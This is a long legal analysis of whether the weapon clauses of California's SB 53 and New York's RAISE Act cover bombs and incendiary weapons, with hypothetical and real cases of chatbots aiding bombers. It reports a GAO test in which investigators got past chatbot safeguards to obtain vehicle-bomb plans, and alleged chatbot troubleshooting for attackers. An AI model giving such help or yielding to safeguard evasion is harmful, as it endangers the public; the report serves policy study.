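Judges can also interpret a word by the words around it, a rule called *noscitur a sociis*. In Panelli's version, the purpose of the whole clause can widen or narrow a word's meaning.

The words listed with "chemical" in the weapon clause give only limited help in interpreting it. Biological and radiological weapons injure living tissue, as poisons do. But a nuclear weapon kills largely by blast and heat, and "nuclear" describes its energy source. A defender of the broad reading could argue that "chemical" should work the same way, so that a weapon powered by a chemical reaction is a chemical weapon.

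This is probably the best argument for the broad reading based on the words of the list, but it makes "chemical" far too broad. Guns would be chemical weapons, and so would any radiological device that used an explosive to scatter its contents. "Radiological" would then add only devices that spread radioactive material in some other way. Under California's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1858*, judges must adopt, where possible, a reading that gives effect to every part of a statute. The broad reading would still give "radiological" some effect, though little.

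Another rule holds that when lawmakers name certain things, they exclude the things they don't name. In *Taylor v. Barker*, a New York court applied it to a statute on collecting debts from wages, and limited the statute to the goods and kinds of work it mentioned. The weapon clause lists four kinds of weapon and has no general words such as "or similar weapon", so under this rule it excludes a fifth kind. The rule answers the argument that the four are only examples, but not the argument that bombs are chemical weapons, which doesn't add a fifth kind. Panelli also called such rules "mere guides" that give way when the legislature's intent is clear from other evidence.

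### The verb "release"

The weapon clause covers help with the "creation or release" of a weapon, and a California court has defined "release" in a case under Proposition 65, a 1986 initiative that forbids businesses to "discharge or release" certain toxic chemicals into sources of drinking water. A consumer group sued Exxon over gasoline residues under 17 former gas stations. Exxon had stopped operating the stations too long ago for anyone to sue over the original leaks, so the group argued that chemicals still spreading through the soil were being released.

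Vogel consulted five dictionaries and rejected the argument. He concluded that "discharge" and "release" mean movement from a confined place to an unconfined one, so something that has already escaped into the ground cannot be discharged or released again.

The definition fits a gas in a cylinder or a germ in a flask very well but a bomb poorly, because detonation destroys the explosive instead of releasing it. This would be a strong argument for the narrow reading if "release" were the only verb in the clause.

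The argument has weaknesses. One of the dictionaries in the opinion also defines a release as letting go of "something caught or held fast", which describes an aircraft dropping a bomb. The clause also refers to releasing a *weapon*, while Proposition 65 is about releasing a chemical. Help with "creation" is also enough by itself, and that word fits a bomb as well as a poison, so the verb "release" supports the narrow reading only slightly, mainly by confirming what the noun already suggests.

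### Borrowing a definition from another statute

Neither state cited section 2332a, the federal statute under which an ordinary bomb is a weapon of mass destruction. A court could still use it, because California courts sometimes interpret a state law in light of a federal law it doesn't mention.

In a 1987 opinion by Justice Panelli, the California Supreme Court considered whether a state commission on job discrimination could award punitive damages. The legislature had originally given the commission its powers in the same words that Congress used for the National Labor Relations Board, and federal courts had held that those words did not authorise such damages. The court presumed that the state commission had the same powers as the federal board and no others.

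That method depends on matching words, and the words here match definitions that don't support the broad reading. Section 229, which is about poisons, uses the term "chemical weapon". The four adjectives together match the Defense Department's definition of weapons of mass destruction, which leaves out explosives. Section 2332a covers bombs through the term "destructive device", and the weapon clause has no similar term.

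Vogel was stricter. The consumer group had cited broader definitions of "release" in a federal law on cleaning up hazardous waste and in state laws on hazardous substances. He called this reliance "completely misplaced" because neither the text of Proposition 65 nor the ballot arguments mentioned those laws, and nothing suggested that voters meant to adopt their definitions.

A court that followed his approach would adopt neither the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon nor section 2332a's definition of a weapon of mass destruction. The narrow reading doesn't need the treaty, because the ordinary meaning of the words gives much the same result. But the argument that the four adjectives are shorthand for weapons of mass destruction, including bombs, fails unless a court borrows a definition from another source.

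Courts can also use state definitions as evidence of what a legislature knew when it chose its words. In *Fairbanks v. Superior Ct*, the Supreme Court of California considered whether a consumer protection law on "goods or services" covered life insurance. An older California consumer law defined "services" very similarly but mentioned insurance. The court presumed that the legislature knew of the older definition and took the fact that it omitted insurance from the newer one as a sign that it meant something different.

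California's Penal Code defines "explosive" and "destructive device", but the legislature used neither term in SB 53. By the reasoning in the insurance case, it probably did not mean to cover what those terms cover. The inference is weaker here because the two consumer laws had almost identical wording, while SB 53 and the Penal Code are about different subjects. In New York, the notes published with *Hellwig* favour readings in harmony with earlier laws on the same subject. The Penal Law's definition of a chemical weapon would then support the narrow reading on explosives, as long as the court could find a reason not to apply the part that adds radiation devices.

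### Words that the legislatures left out

Both states have rules against judges adding to statutes. Section 1858 of California's Code of Civil Procedure forbids a judge "to insert what has been omitted, or to omit what has been inserted". New York courts quote a similar rule from section 74 of the volume on statutes in McKinney's, an annotated edition of the state's laws. Under that rule, a court cannot supply a provision that it is reasonable to suppose the legislature left out on purpose, and an omission may indicate that the legislature meant to exclude the matter. A trial judge relied on the rule in *Buffalo Building Trades Council of the Buffalo Board of Education Employees*, refusing to infer a school board's power to set salaries from its general power to create and abolish jobs.

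These rules would stop a court from adding "or explosive" to the weapon clause, but they don't determine what the existing words mean. A court could read "chemical" as already including explosives without breaking them. The New York rule also requires some reason to think that the omission was deliberate, and the history of the weapon clause does not show that anyone in either legislature thought about bombs.

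The history does include one change a court could use, the loss of SB 1047's catch-all for other grave harms. In the life insurance case, the Supreme Court of California made a similar comparison with a model law that the legislature had adapted. The model law listed insurance as a service, and California's version did not. The court took this as evidence that the legislature meant to leave insurance out, even though the history did not explain the omission.

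SB 1047 is a weaker comparison. It never became law, and Panelli warned that unpassed bills have little value as evidence of intent. But he was discussing bills that the legislature had failed to pass, and both houses passed SB 1047. The stronger objection is that the catch-all had no examples, so dropping it shows that the list in SB 53 is closed but doesn't show how far the word "chemical" extends.

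Committee analyses are a more direct guide to that word. The judges in the life insurance case cited one to show where their statute came from, so a court could consider the analyses of this clause too. Those analyses summarised it as covering "CBRN" weapons and discussed chemical weapons only as poisons, which fairly clearly favours the narrow reading. But the same judges thought they didn't need the history, because the text was unambiguous, and looked at it only "from an abundance of caution".

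### The best case for the broad reading

The strongest argument for a broader reading is section 5(b) of SB 53, which requires that the Act be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". One purpose in its findings is to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced AI systems, including risks from malicious use. The thresholds for casualties and damage are the same for every kind of weapon, and policymakers would want to know about a model that supplied the expertise for a bomb that could kill 200 people.

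A court could also consider that the narrow reading awkwardly separates gas attacks from equally deadly bombings. Panelli repeated the principle that courts should interpret statutes with common sense, in a way that leads to "wise policy rather than mischief or absurdity". Since the Act mainly requires companies to assess and disclose risks, a broad reading would not outlaw anything people now do innocently. It would require some extra testing and paperwork from a few very large companies.

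There is precedent for reading a statute this generously. In *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court (American Standard, Inc.)* (Mosk 1996), the Attorney General was suing companies over taps that leached lead, and the California Supreme Court had to decide whether tap water is a "source of drinking water" under Proposition 65. The court ruled for the Attorney General. In a passage that Vogel later quoted, it described Proposition 65 as a law to protect the public that courts should construe broadly for that purpose.

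A judge could read "chemical weapon" to cover explosives, but probably would not. There is a respectable argument for that reading, which is that an explosive is a chemical, a bomb is a weapon, the statute does not define "chemical weapon", and the legislature asked courts to resolve doubts in favour of its purposes.

One reason is that a liberal-construction rule does not make clear language ambiguous. In the life insurance case, the buyers relied on a rule in the consumer law that was almost identical to section 5(b). The Supreme Court of California said that such a rule matters only when the language is ambiguous and the legislature's intent is in doubt. The consumer law defined "services", which made the answer easier, and a judge might well find an undefined phrase more open. But a phrase is not ambiguous merely because someone can read each word separately and give it its widest meaning.

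The job discrimination case is an even worse precedent for the broad reading. Dyna-Med fired Linda Olander about five hours after she settled a complaint against the company, and the commission awarded her $7,500 in punitive damages. The law was to be construed liberally, and its list of remedies began with "including, but not limited to". The California Supreme Court still held that the commission could order only remedies similar to those on the list. The list of weapons is closed, so section 5(b) seems even less likely to extend it to a different kind of weapon.

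A defender of the broad reading can fairly point out that Panelli stressed how extraordinary punitive damages are, and that a duty to assess and disclose a risk is much milder. But that difference affects only how cautious the court should be, and the court would still have to add words that the text lacks.

Vogel had to address the tap water decision directly. Environmental groups argued that a narrow definition of "release" would undermine a law whose drafters had promised tough enforcement. He refused to treat the law as a "blank slate" for any environmental remedy. If existing laws left a gap, he wrote, the answer was new legislation or another initiative. The tap water decision also stretched the words much less, since people drink from taps and would not be surprised to hear one called a source of drinking water.

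SB 53 has mixed purposes. Its findings call for "targeted interventions" that balance the technology's benefits against its risks, and a targeted law can cover some routes to mass casualties and leave out others. A court or agency could reasonably use Section 5(b) to include a weapon on the edge of one of the four categories, such as one that both burns and poisons, but is very unlikely to use it to add conventional explosives as a fifth category.

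The RAISE Act has no instruction like section 5(b) to construe it liberally, though it does have a provision that keeps the rest of the Act in force if a court strikes down part of it. A New York judge would need some other authority to read the clause generously. The same words could therefore have a slightly wider meaning in California than in New York, but the difference would matter only in close cases.

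### Who could settle the meaning

New York can settle the question more easily than California. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act authorises an office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt rules to implement the Act, and a rule could define "chemical weapon". A definition based on toxicity would be legally safe because it would only state the ordinary meaning.

A rule that included high explosives could be challenged. In California, an agency's early interpretation of a new law carries great weight, but Panelli also wrote that regulations that enlarge a statute are void. A New York court would probably have similar doubts if an office gave itself authority over a kind of weapon the Act doesn't name.

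The office may not need to take that risk. Under the same section, it can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency in line with the Act's purpose. It could try to use this power to ask large developers whether they test if their models can help with explosives, without deciding whether a bomb is a chemical weapon. A developer might object that the Act's purpose is limited to catastrophic risk as defined, but a request for information is easier to defend than a new definition.

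California's agencies have much less room to interpret the undefined words, since the Department of Technology's annual review does not cover the weapon clause. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, can make rules only to designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as California's. Developers may then follow that document instead.

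If such a document expressly covered explosives, a developer that chose to follow it would have to report incidents involving them, and failing to do so would violate SB 53. But this would affect only those developers' incident reports, not the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's office has the same power to designate federal standards.

That leaves the legislature, which can amend the clause, and the Attorney General, who decides which cases to bring. The Attorney General could announce an interpretation of the clause without suing anyone, and companies would have good reason to pay attention. But it would not bind a court. Panelli gave less weight to the discrimination commission's interpretation because it came more than 20 years after the law.

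A developer's own promises may matter sooner than the undefined words. Both states penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its published framework for managing catastrophic risk. If a company writes in its framework that it will test its models for help with large bombs and then doesn't, an attorney general could sue over the broken commitment. The company could make the awkward argument that its published safety commitment isn't enforceable, because a framework has legal force only for catastrophic risks as the Act defines them. That would again raise the question of what "chemical" means.

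## AI help with high explosives

The meaning of the weapon clause matters most in practice for conventional bombs, because a large one can kill more than 50 people and attackers have already asked chatbots about explosives. The legal definitions fairly clearly support the narrow reading, which leaves such bombs out. If a court chose the broad reading, the exclusion for public information would still cover many of a chatbot's answers about explosives, though probably not good advice about a particular device.

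### Three arguments for covering bombs

The legal definitions of a chemical weapon depend mainly on toxicity, and a bomb kills by its blast. This weakens the simplest argument for counting explosives as chemical weapons, which relies on the fact that they are chemicals and do their damage by releasing energy in a chemical reaction.

Part of this argument still holds for poisonous explosives such as TNT, which count as chemical weapons on a literal reading of New York's Penal Law. But if the RAISE Act followed that reading, whether it covered a bomb would depend on how poisonous the filling is, which has almost nothing to do with how many people the bomb kills.

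The weapon clause doesn't use the term "weapon of mass destruction," so it doesn't cover a truck bomb like Timothy McVeigh's merely because federal law classes the bomb as one. The federal statute, section 2332a, doesn't class ordinary bombs as chemical weapons either. A prosecutor could therefore correctly charge a bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction while the developer of the bomber's chatbot correctly maintained that no chemical weapon was involved.

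Section 2332a shows that Congress thought bombings could deserve the same punishment as gas attacks, so nobody can defend the narrow reading on the ground that bombing is a lesser crime. The equal punishment is a good reason for a legislature to add explosives to the clause, but it doesn't change what "chemical" means.

The last argument, that a large bomb can pass both laws' casualty threshold, is not enough because the definition of catastrophic risk also requires the model to do one of the things on its list. If harm alone were enough, the list would be pointless, and a model's bad advice on designing a bridge could count as a catastrophic risk.

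The threshold does make the broad reading more workable as policy. One objection to counting explosives is that the clause would then cover hand grenades and pipe bombs, but these rarely injure enough people to meet the threshold. The broad reading still needs support from the words of the clause.

### A truck bomb under the clause

Suppose a man spends several weeks asking a chatbot for help with a truck bomb that contains only conventional explosives. The chatbot answers as well as a military engineer could and corrects his mistakes as he goes. He parks the truck outside an office building, and the explosion kills 60 people.

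The advice counts under either law's main definition only if the developer used enough computing power in training for the model to be a frontier model. The RAISE Act also requires the model to have a link to New York State. The bombing could happen anywhere, even outside the United States, because neither definition limits where the harm occurs.

The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and recent tests are strong evidence that this one is foreseeable. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that two of the four produced information for building and detonating a vehicle bomb meant to cause mass casualties. The chatbots' safeguards reacted in every test, but investigators got past them with common techniques.

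The investigators checked the instructions partly by asking a bomb squad commander about them, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They ran only one test on each chatbot, which is too few to show how often a would-be bomber would succeed. The companies told the GAO that they had since improved their safeguards. Still, a developer that has read the report knows this kind of misuse is possible.

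The developer's handling of the model must also contribute materially to the deaths. The bomber chose the target and built the device, but a contribution can be material without being the main cause, and weeks of expert correction probably qualify. The RAISE Act, unlike SB 53, expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else may be responsible for the harm. That argument would not help much here, because the definition requires a material contribution, not primary responsibility.

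The example easily meets the harm threshold. Both laws count deaths and serious injuries together, so a bomb that killed 20 people and seriously injured 35 would also meet it. A single truck explosion is also clearly one incident.

This case assumes that the model gave "expert-level" help in creating a weapon. On the narrow reading, the weapons branch of the definition doesn't cover that help, because the weapon was not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. The other branches don't cover it either, since a person directed the model throughout and the model never escaped control. If the model had planned and carried out the bombing without meaningful human oversight, the branch on autonomous crimes would cover the bombing as murder, whatever the weapon.

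On the broad reading, the bomb is a chemical weapon, and the next question is whether any of the definition's three exclusions applies. The exclusion for lawful activities of the federal government doesn't cover the bombing. The exclusion for harm that a model causes in combination with other software doesn't apply either, because it covers only models that did not contribute materially to the harm. The developer's best remaining defence is the exclusion for public information.

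### Information that is already public

Neither law counts a risk from a model's answers as catastrophic if the public can get the same information "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. California added the exclusion in late amendments to SB 53, according to the online explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, and New York's law has the same wording.

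The exclusion applies to every weapon in the clause, but it would remove more of the help with explosives than with something like a new nerve agent, because so much about explosives is already public. Jordan Derrick, a Missouri man, had allegedly begun posting videos with step-by-step instructions for making explosives by September 2023. The Justice Department says that Shamsud-Din Jabbar, who attacked New Orleans on 1 January 2025, used videos downloaded from Derrick's public accounts. The devices Jabbar planted were consistent with the videos, although they did not detonate.

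If a chatbot had given Jabbar the same instructions, the exclusion would have covered them, however dangerous they were. Because the exclusion is written in the present tense, it might no longer apply once every public copy of the videos had disappeared. Neither law specifies how easy the public source must be to find, so an obscure forum or an old library manual may be enough.

"Form" is the most difficult word in the exclusion, because a plan for a bombing may consist entirely of facts that anyone can look up, even if nobody has published the plan as a whole. In its tests, GAO found that the information "wasn't new", but that the chatbots turned it into workable plans within hours, while a person would have needed weeks or months.

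A developer would quote the first half of that finding and an attorney general the second, and the attorney general probably has the better argument. If it were enough for each fact to be public, the words "in a substantially similar form" would add very little. The two bomb plots in GAO's tests targeted a hotel parking garage and a convention centre, with proposed dates around scheduled events, and probably no website offered anything similar. But "substantially" allows some rewriting, so a developer whose chatbot only summarised a public manual would probably still be protected.

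Tailored troubleshooting is harder to fit within the exclusion. If the truck bomber describes a failed test and the model works out what went wrong, its answer depends on what he told it. A textbook may contain the general principle, but not a diagnosis of his device.

The developer could argue that the model only picked out a fact from the textbook. That is reasonable for a single, well-known mistake, but much less so after weeks of conversation in which the model has repeatedly worked out which of many public facts matters and checked the result. Choosing and applying the right facts is most of what an expert adds. The weapon clause is about "assistance", while the exclusion covers only "information", so the developer would have to show that its model only passed on what was already public.

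The comparison with a human expert supports this view. Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* quotes Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore who has seen chatbots take on new roles in attacks by lone individuals. Dass recalls the earlier "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who contacted others through social media. Nobody would call a planner's private coaching publicly accessible just because the planner had learned from published books. The article also describes people using chatbots to design explosive devices and troubleshoot weapons, the kind of help least likely to be excluded.

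GNET (2026), a publisher of research on extremism and technology, similarly argues that the information is often already online, but that would-be attackers lack a "bridge" between having it and acting on it. Its article draws on tests in February 2026 by Alice, which works on AI safety and so has a commercial interest in the problem. The article gives building a bomb and fixing a failed bacterial culture as examples of the same kind of help. Help with the culture could count as help with a biological weapon on any reading of the weapon clause, but help with the bomb would count only on the broad reading.

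Neither law specifies who must prove that information was public. In practice, the developer would probably have to identify a public source, since it has the record of the conversation and is relying on the exclusion.

In the truck-bomb example, the exclusion probably doesn't apply because of the weeks of correction. If it doesn't, the case meets every part of the definition on the broad reading. If the man had asked only for a recipe that was already on a public website, the exclusion would apply, even with 60 people dead.

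### Bombings in which attackers used chatbots

Three real bombings caused much less harm than this example, and the chatbot help that officials disclosed was also much more limited. All three happened before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they can only illustrate how the clause would work.

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. Police said he had asked ChatGPT how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to buy a phone anonymously, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity.

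OpenAI made that statement before SB 53 existed, but it closely matches the exclusion for public information. Officials did not disclose what ChatGPT had told him about explosives, as TRT World's *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast* (2025) points out, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's account. The sheriff called the use of AI a "game-changer", but most of the questions police described sound like ones a search engine could have answered, and nothing they released shows expert-level help.

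The truck carried about 27 kilograms of pyrotechnic material, and the explosion caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel, according to MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025). The threshold counts only deaths and serious injuries, so it would include none of the seven.

The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 was more destructive. Guy Edward Bartkus drove a car bomb to the clinic, destroying its building and damaging others nearby. Records from an AI chat application show that he had researched how to make powerful explosions in January, according to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. The announcement does not include the application's answers, and officials did not name the application, according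 to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

It would also be hard to show that the chatbot contributed materially. An analysis of the site suggested that the bomb could have contained the chemical Bartkus had researched, but could not confirm it, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025). Bartkus allegedly also had help from a man who sent him explosive ingredients and stayed at his home while the two were "running experiments".

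Hernandez (2025), in *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died*, reported that investigators believed Bartkus was the only person killed, and that four others were injured. Even if all four injuries were serious, five casualties would be about a tenth of the number the threshold requires. Damage to a clinic and its surroundings would also be very unlikely to approach $1 billion.

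The deadliest of the three was a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi on 10 November 2025. It killed 11 people and injured several others, according to IANS's *Red Fort bomb blast case*. India's National Investigation Agency made the allegations about AI in a 7,500-page chargesheet that it filed against ten people in May 2026. The agency links the group to an offshoot of al-Qaeda, according to Deccan Chronicle's *NIA*.

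The agency alleges that one of the accused, Jasir Bilal Wani, used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about bomb designs, rockets and explosive mixtures. He allegedly followed online tutorials and AI-generated answers as he experimented, according to The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (2026). If the allegation is true, this case is the closest of the three to tailored troubleshooting. But Wani's use of public tutorials suggests at least some of the information was available elsewhere. The reported death toll is also about a fifth of the threshold.

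Both laws define a reportable incident to include "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", without repeating the figure of 50. The more natural reading is that a risk of more than 50 casualties materialises only when there are more than 50 casualties, though someone could argue that a smaller bombing counts if the bomb could have killed hundreds. On the first reading, the Delhi bombing would not have been reportable as such harm even if it had happened in 2026 and every explosive counted as a chemical weapon.

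The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute, identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The count is not limited to bombings. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026) also describes interviews with militants from Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. The interviews indicated that armed groups use chatbots to make their explosive devices more powerful. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model.

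### What developers would have to do

Which reading applies matters most before an attack, because developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risks whether or not anyone has been hurt. Neither law prohibits a company from releasing a model that is good at helping with bombs, but under the broad reading, a large frontier developer would have to address that danger in its published framework, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous and how it responds.

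California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" these matters, while New York requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. If explosives were covered, a sentence saying the developer considers the risk low might satisfy California's law but would be less likely to satisfy New York's.

Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, and the results, whenever they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. These summaries would have to include any explosives assessments the company carried out under its framework. Developers must separately send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use of their models. Those summaries would change much less, because someone planning a bombing is more likely to be a customer than an employee.

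Under the broad reading, the developer would have to report to the state after the truck bombing in the example. California gives the developer 15 days from when it discovers the incident. New York gives 72 hours, which can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a reportable incident has occurred. A developer in either state might first have to connect the bomber to an account and read the conversations.

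These reports are exempt from public records laws, but the agencies that receive them must send an anonymised summary each year to the governor and to the legislature or its leaders. This requirement starts in 2027 in California and in 2028 in New York. If the narrow reading is correct, developers do not have to report bombings like the one in the example, and the summaries could omit them.

Both laws set a shorter deadline of 24 hours for telling the police or another suitable authority about a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For harm from a weapon, that term covers only harm that has already happened. So if a company notices a user planning a truck bomb, neither law's incident rules would normally require it to tell anyone, even on the broad reading. The duty could apply after a first explosion if the bomber seemed likely to strike again.

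The penalties are modest for large frontier developers. Even New York's maximum, $3 million for a repeat violation, is less than 0.6% of such a developer's annual revenue, which must exceed $500 million for it to count as "large". Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but neither state's law sets a civil penalty for them if they don't.

In California, the reading also affects how well SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects a safety employee who reports that a model can help build truck bombs. On the broad reading, the chapter could cover the report as a warning about a catastrophic risk. If the employee showed that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's retaliation, the employer would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

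On the narrow reading, the danger may be real, but it doesn't result from a "catastrophic risk" as the law defines it. The employee could still rely on the chapter's other ground, a reasonable belief that the company has violated SB 53. For example, the company might have promised in its framework to test whether its model would help with explosives and then skipped the tests.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, with monthly updates on any investigation. To use this channel, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk or that the company broke the law. An employee who honestly thinks the clause covers bombs can therefore probably use the channel, even if a court later adopts the narrow reading.

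## AI help with incendiary weapons

Incendiary weapons are a harder case than explosives because the main treaty on them defines them partly by a chemical reaction, and white phosphorus, a common filling, can poison people as well as burn them. A large fire can also exceed the AI laws' property damage threshold while killing few people. But the treaty classifies incendiaries as conventional weapons, and only a device meant to poison people clearly falls within the weapon clause.

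### The chemical reaction in Protocol III

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Incendiary Weapons* is the third protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and took effect in December 1983. It defines an incendiary weapon as one "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people with flame or heat produced by "a chemical reaction of a substance delivered on the target".

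This wording supports the broad reading, especially because the reaction can continue on a victim's skin, unlike a high explosive's. Some histories, such as the Nautilus Institute's, also group fire with poison.

But the phrase only identifies the source of the heat, presumably to exclude nuclear weapons and lasers, which can also burn people. The injury in the definition is a burn, and governments put the definition in a treaty on conventional weapons.

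They also chose much milder rules than those for chemical weapons. *Regulation of White Phosphorus Weapons in International Law* (Christensen, 2016) describes four prohibitions in Protocol III. Three protect civilians, with stricter limits on incendiaries dropped from aircraft than on those fired from the ground, and the fourth protects forests and other plant cover. The protocol does not prohibit using incendiaries against enemy soldiers.

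If every incendiary were a chemical weapon, countries that have joined both treaties would have detailed rules for using weapons that the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids them to own.

Incendiary weapons have a separate treaty history from chemical and biological weapons. GICHD's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, from a Geneva centre that works on landmine clearance, traces the ban on chemical and biological weapons through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the later treaties of 1972 and 1993. Efforts to regulate incendiaries started in the 1970s, largely because of napalm, according to UNODA's *Incendiary Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office. In 1972 the General Assembly called incendiaries "a category of arms viewed with horror". Governments still gave them their own rules, much as the UN's experts had classed napalm with high explosives in 1969.

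### White phosphorus

White phosphorus is a waxy solid that catches fire by itself in air at about 44 °C and gives off dense white smoke. Armies use it to hide their movements, light up a battlefield, mark targets, start fires and drive enemy fighters out of cover.

Burning phosphorus damages skin with its flames, and a combustion product reacts with water in the skin to form corrosive acids. Phosphorus can also enter the body through the wound and damage the liver, kidneys and heart. In a closed space, the smoke can inflame the airways.

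Christensen concludes that white phosphorus and its smoke are toxic chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Ibbotson and Shang (2025), in *Is White phosphorus an inhumane weapon?*, lean toward the opposite view because white phosphorus reacts with oxygen and burns people mainly by heat. Christensen has the better argument, because absorbed phosphorus damages the organs through chemical action on life processes, even if most of the injury is an ordinary burn.

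Being toxic does not make it a chemical weapon, since the treaty's test also depends on purpose. The same shell can therefore get different answers:

| Use of white phosphorus | Property the user relies on | Chemical weapon under the treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke screen, lighting or marking a target | Smoke or light | No |
| Burning equipment or buildings | Heat | No |
| Burning people | Heat, although poisoning may worsen the injury | Probably not |
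| Driving fighters out of cover | Fire and irritating smoke | Disputed |
| Poisoning people | Toxicity | Yes |

The BBC reported in November 2005 that OPCW spokesman Peter Kaiser said using white phosphorus for smoke was legitimate, but using its toxic or caustic properties as a weapon was prohibited. The OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, spoke more bluntly in 2019, when he dismissed allegations that Turkey had used it as a chemical weapon in Syria. He told reporters that white phosphorus "does not fall under the chemical weapons convention", according to *Turkish military did not use chemical weapons in Syria, OPCW says* (2019), in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah.

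Kaiser's answer fits the treaty better. Arias was probably describing the usual military uses, because a blanket exemption for any toxic chemical would contradict the treaty's rule that a chemical's intended purpose determines whether it counts as a weapon.

The hardest dispute is over Fallujah, Iraq, where American forces fired white phosphorus into fighters' positions in 2004. A Pentagon spokesman, Barry Venable, said the "combined effects of the fire and smoke" would drive the fighters out so that high explosives could kill them. The lawyers Christensen discusses disagree about whether this tactic depended on toxicity. Gary Solis, I.J. MacLeod and A.P.V. Rogers think it did not, while Roman Reyhani and Joseph Tessier think it did.

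Christensen agrees with Reyhani and Tessier, arguing that the smoke worked by temporarily incapacitating the fighters, which is enough under the treaty. But he concedes that the tactic might have succeeded even with non-toxic smoke, because the flames and the fear of them could have driven the fighters from their positions.

His second argument, which avoids the problem, is that the treaty separately forbids armies to use riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare, and the smoke irritates people in a similar way. This is a stronger objection to the tactic, but it does little to clarify what "chemical weapon" means, since the United States maintains that riot control agents are a separate category.

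More recent disputes have been about burns. In *Uncontrolled Burn*, a Human Rights Watch report, Docherty (2026) documents 23 Israeli uses of white phosphorus in southern Lebanon between March and May 2026. She argues that bursting it in the air over populated areas breaks the general laws of war, but that no treaty specifically covers these munitions. Protocol III generally doesn't cover them because their makers design them for smoke or light, even though they burn people as badly as weapons designed as incendiaries. This gap would not exist if the Chemical Weapons Convention already covered such burns.

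Governments are unlikely to close this gap soon. Docherty told Anadolu Agency, Turkey's state news agency, that a small number of countries blocked a proposal for dedicated talks on incendiary weapons at a conference in Geneva in November 2026 (*Israel's use of white phosphorus in Gaza, Lebanon violates international law*, 2026).

Under the AI laws, a developer can't classify white phosphorus by its name alone. If a model gives expert help to someone who wants to poison people in a closed room with the smoke, the weapon clause applies even on the narrow reading. The clause probably doesn't apply if the user wants a device that burns down a building.

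A device meant to both burn and poison people is a borderline case, and the two states might treat it differently. SB 53 is to be construed liberally, which gives a California court some reason to include it. In New York, white phosphorus, like TNT, fits the literal wording of the Penal Law's definition regardless of the user's intent, but smoke that could only irritate people would not meet the definition's requirement of serious physical injury.

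### Napalm and other firebombs

Napalm is thickened fuel that sticks to what it hits and burns. It would be almost as effective if it were not poisonous. The same is true of a petrol bomb, although petrol is poisonous.

A firebomb does not meet the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon just because its smoke happens to kill people. A defender of the broad reading could argue that the smoke poisons its victims, but the definition depends on what the weapon is designed to do. Christensen considers a similar objection and notes that nobody calls a wood fire a chemical weapon, although it produces carbon monoxide. A weapon designed to poison people with carbon monoxide would be one, however common the gas is, so the definition would cover a device built to fill a shelter with it.

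A court that used Protocol III's definition to decide which incendiaries count as "chemical" would include napalm and exclude most white phosphorus shells, because the definition depends on what a weapon was mainly designed to do. The toxicity test excludes napalm and sometimes includes white phosphorus. Protocol III's definition would be an odd choice because it would count the less poisonous substance as the chemical weapon.

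American law also treats incendiary weapons separately from chemical ones. Section 2332a covers an incendiary bomb as a destructive device, and California's definition of a weapon of mass destruction mentions fire only in its rule on aircraft, vessels and vehicles. That rule might cover driving a fuel tanker into a crowded building to start a fire, but it would not cover carrying in a can of petrol to do the same.

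A prosecutor could instead rely on California's rule on releasing hazardous industrial materials. Pouring out petrol fits the word "release" much better than detonating dynamite does, so this argument works better for arson than for bombing. But it would also make many ordinary arsons count as attacks with weapons of mass destruction.

### Wildfires and the $1 billion threshold

The harm threshold is easier to meet with a fire than with most other attacks, because a wildfire that reaches an expensive suburb can easily do more than $1 billion of damage even if nobody dies.

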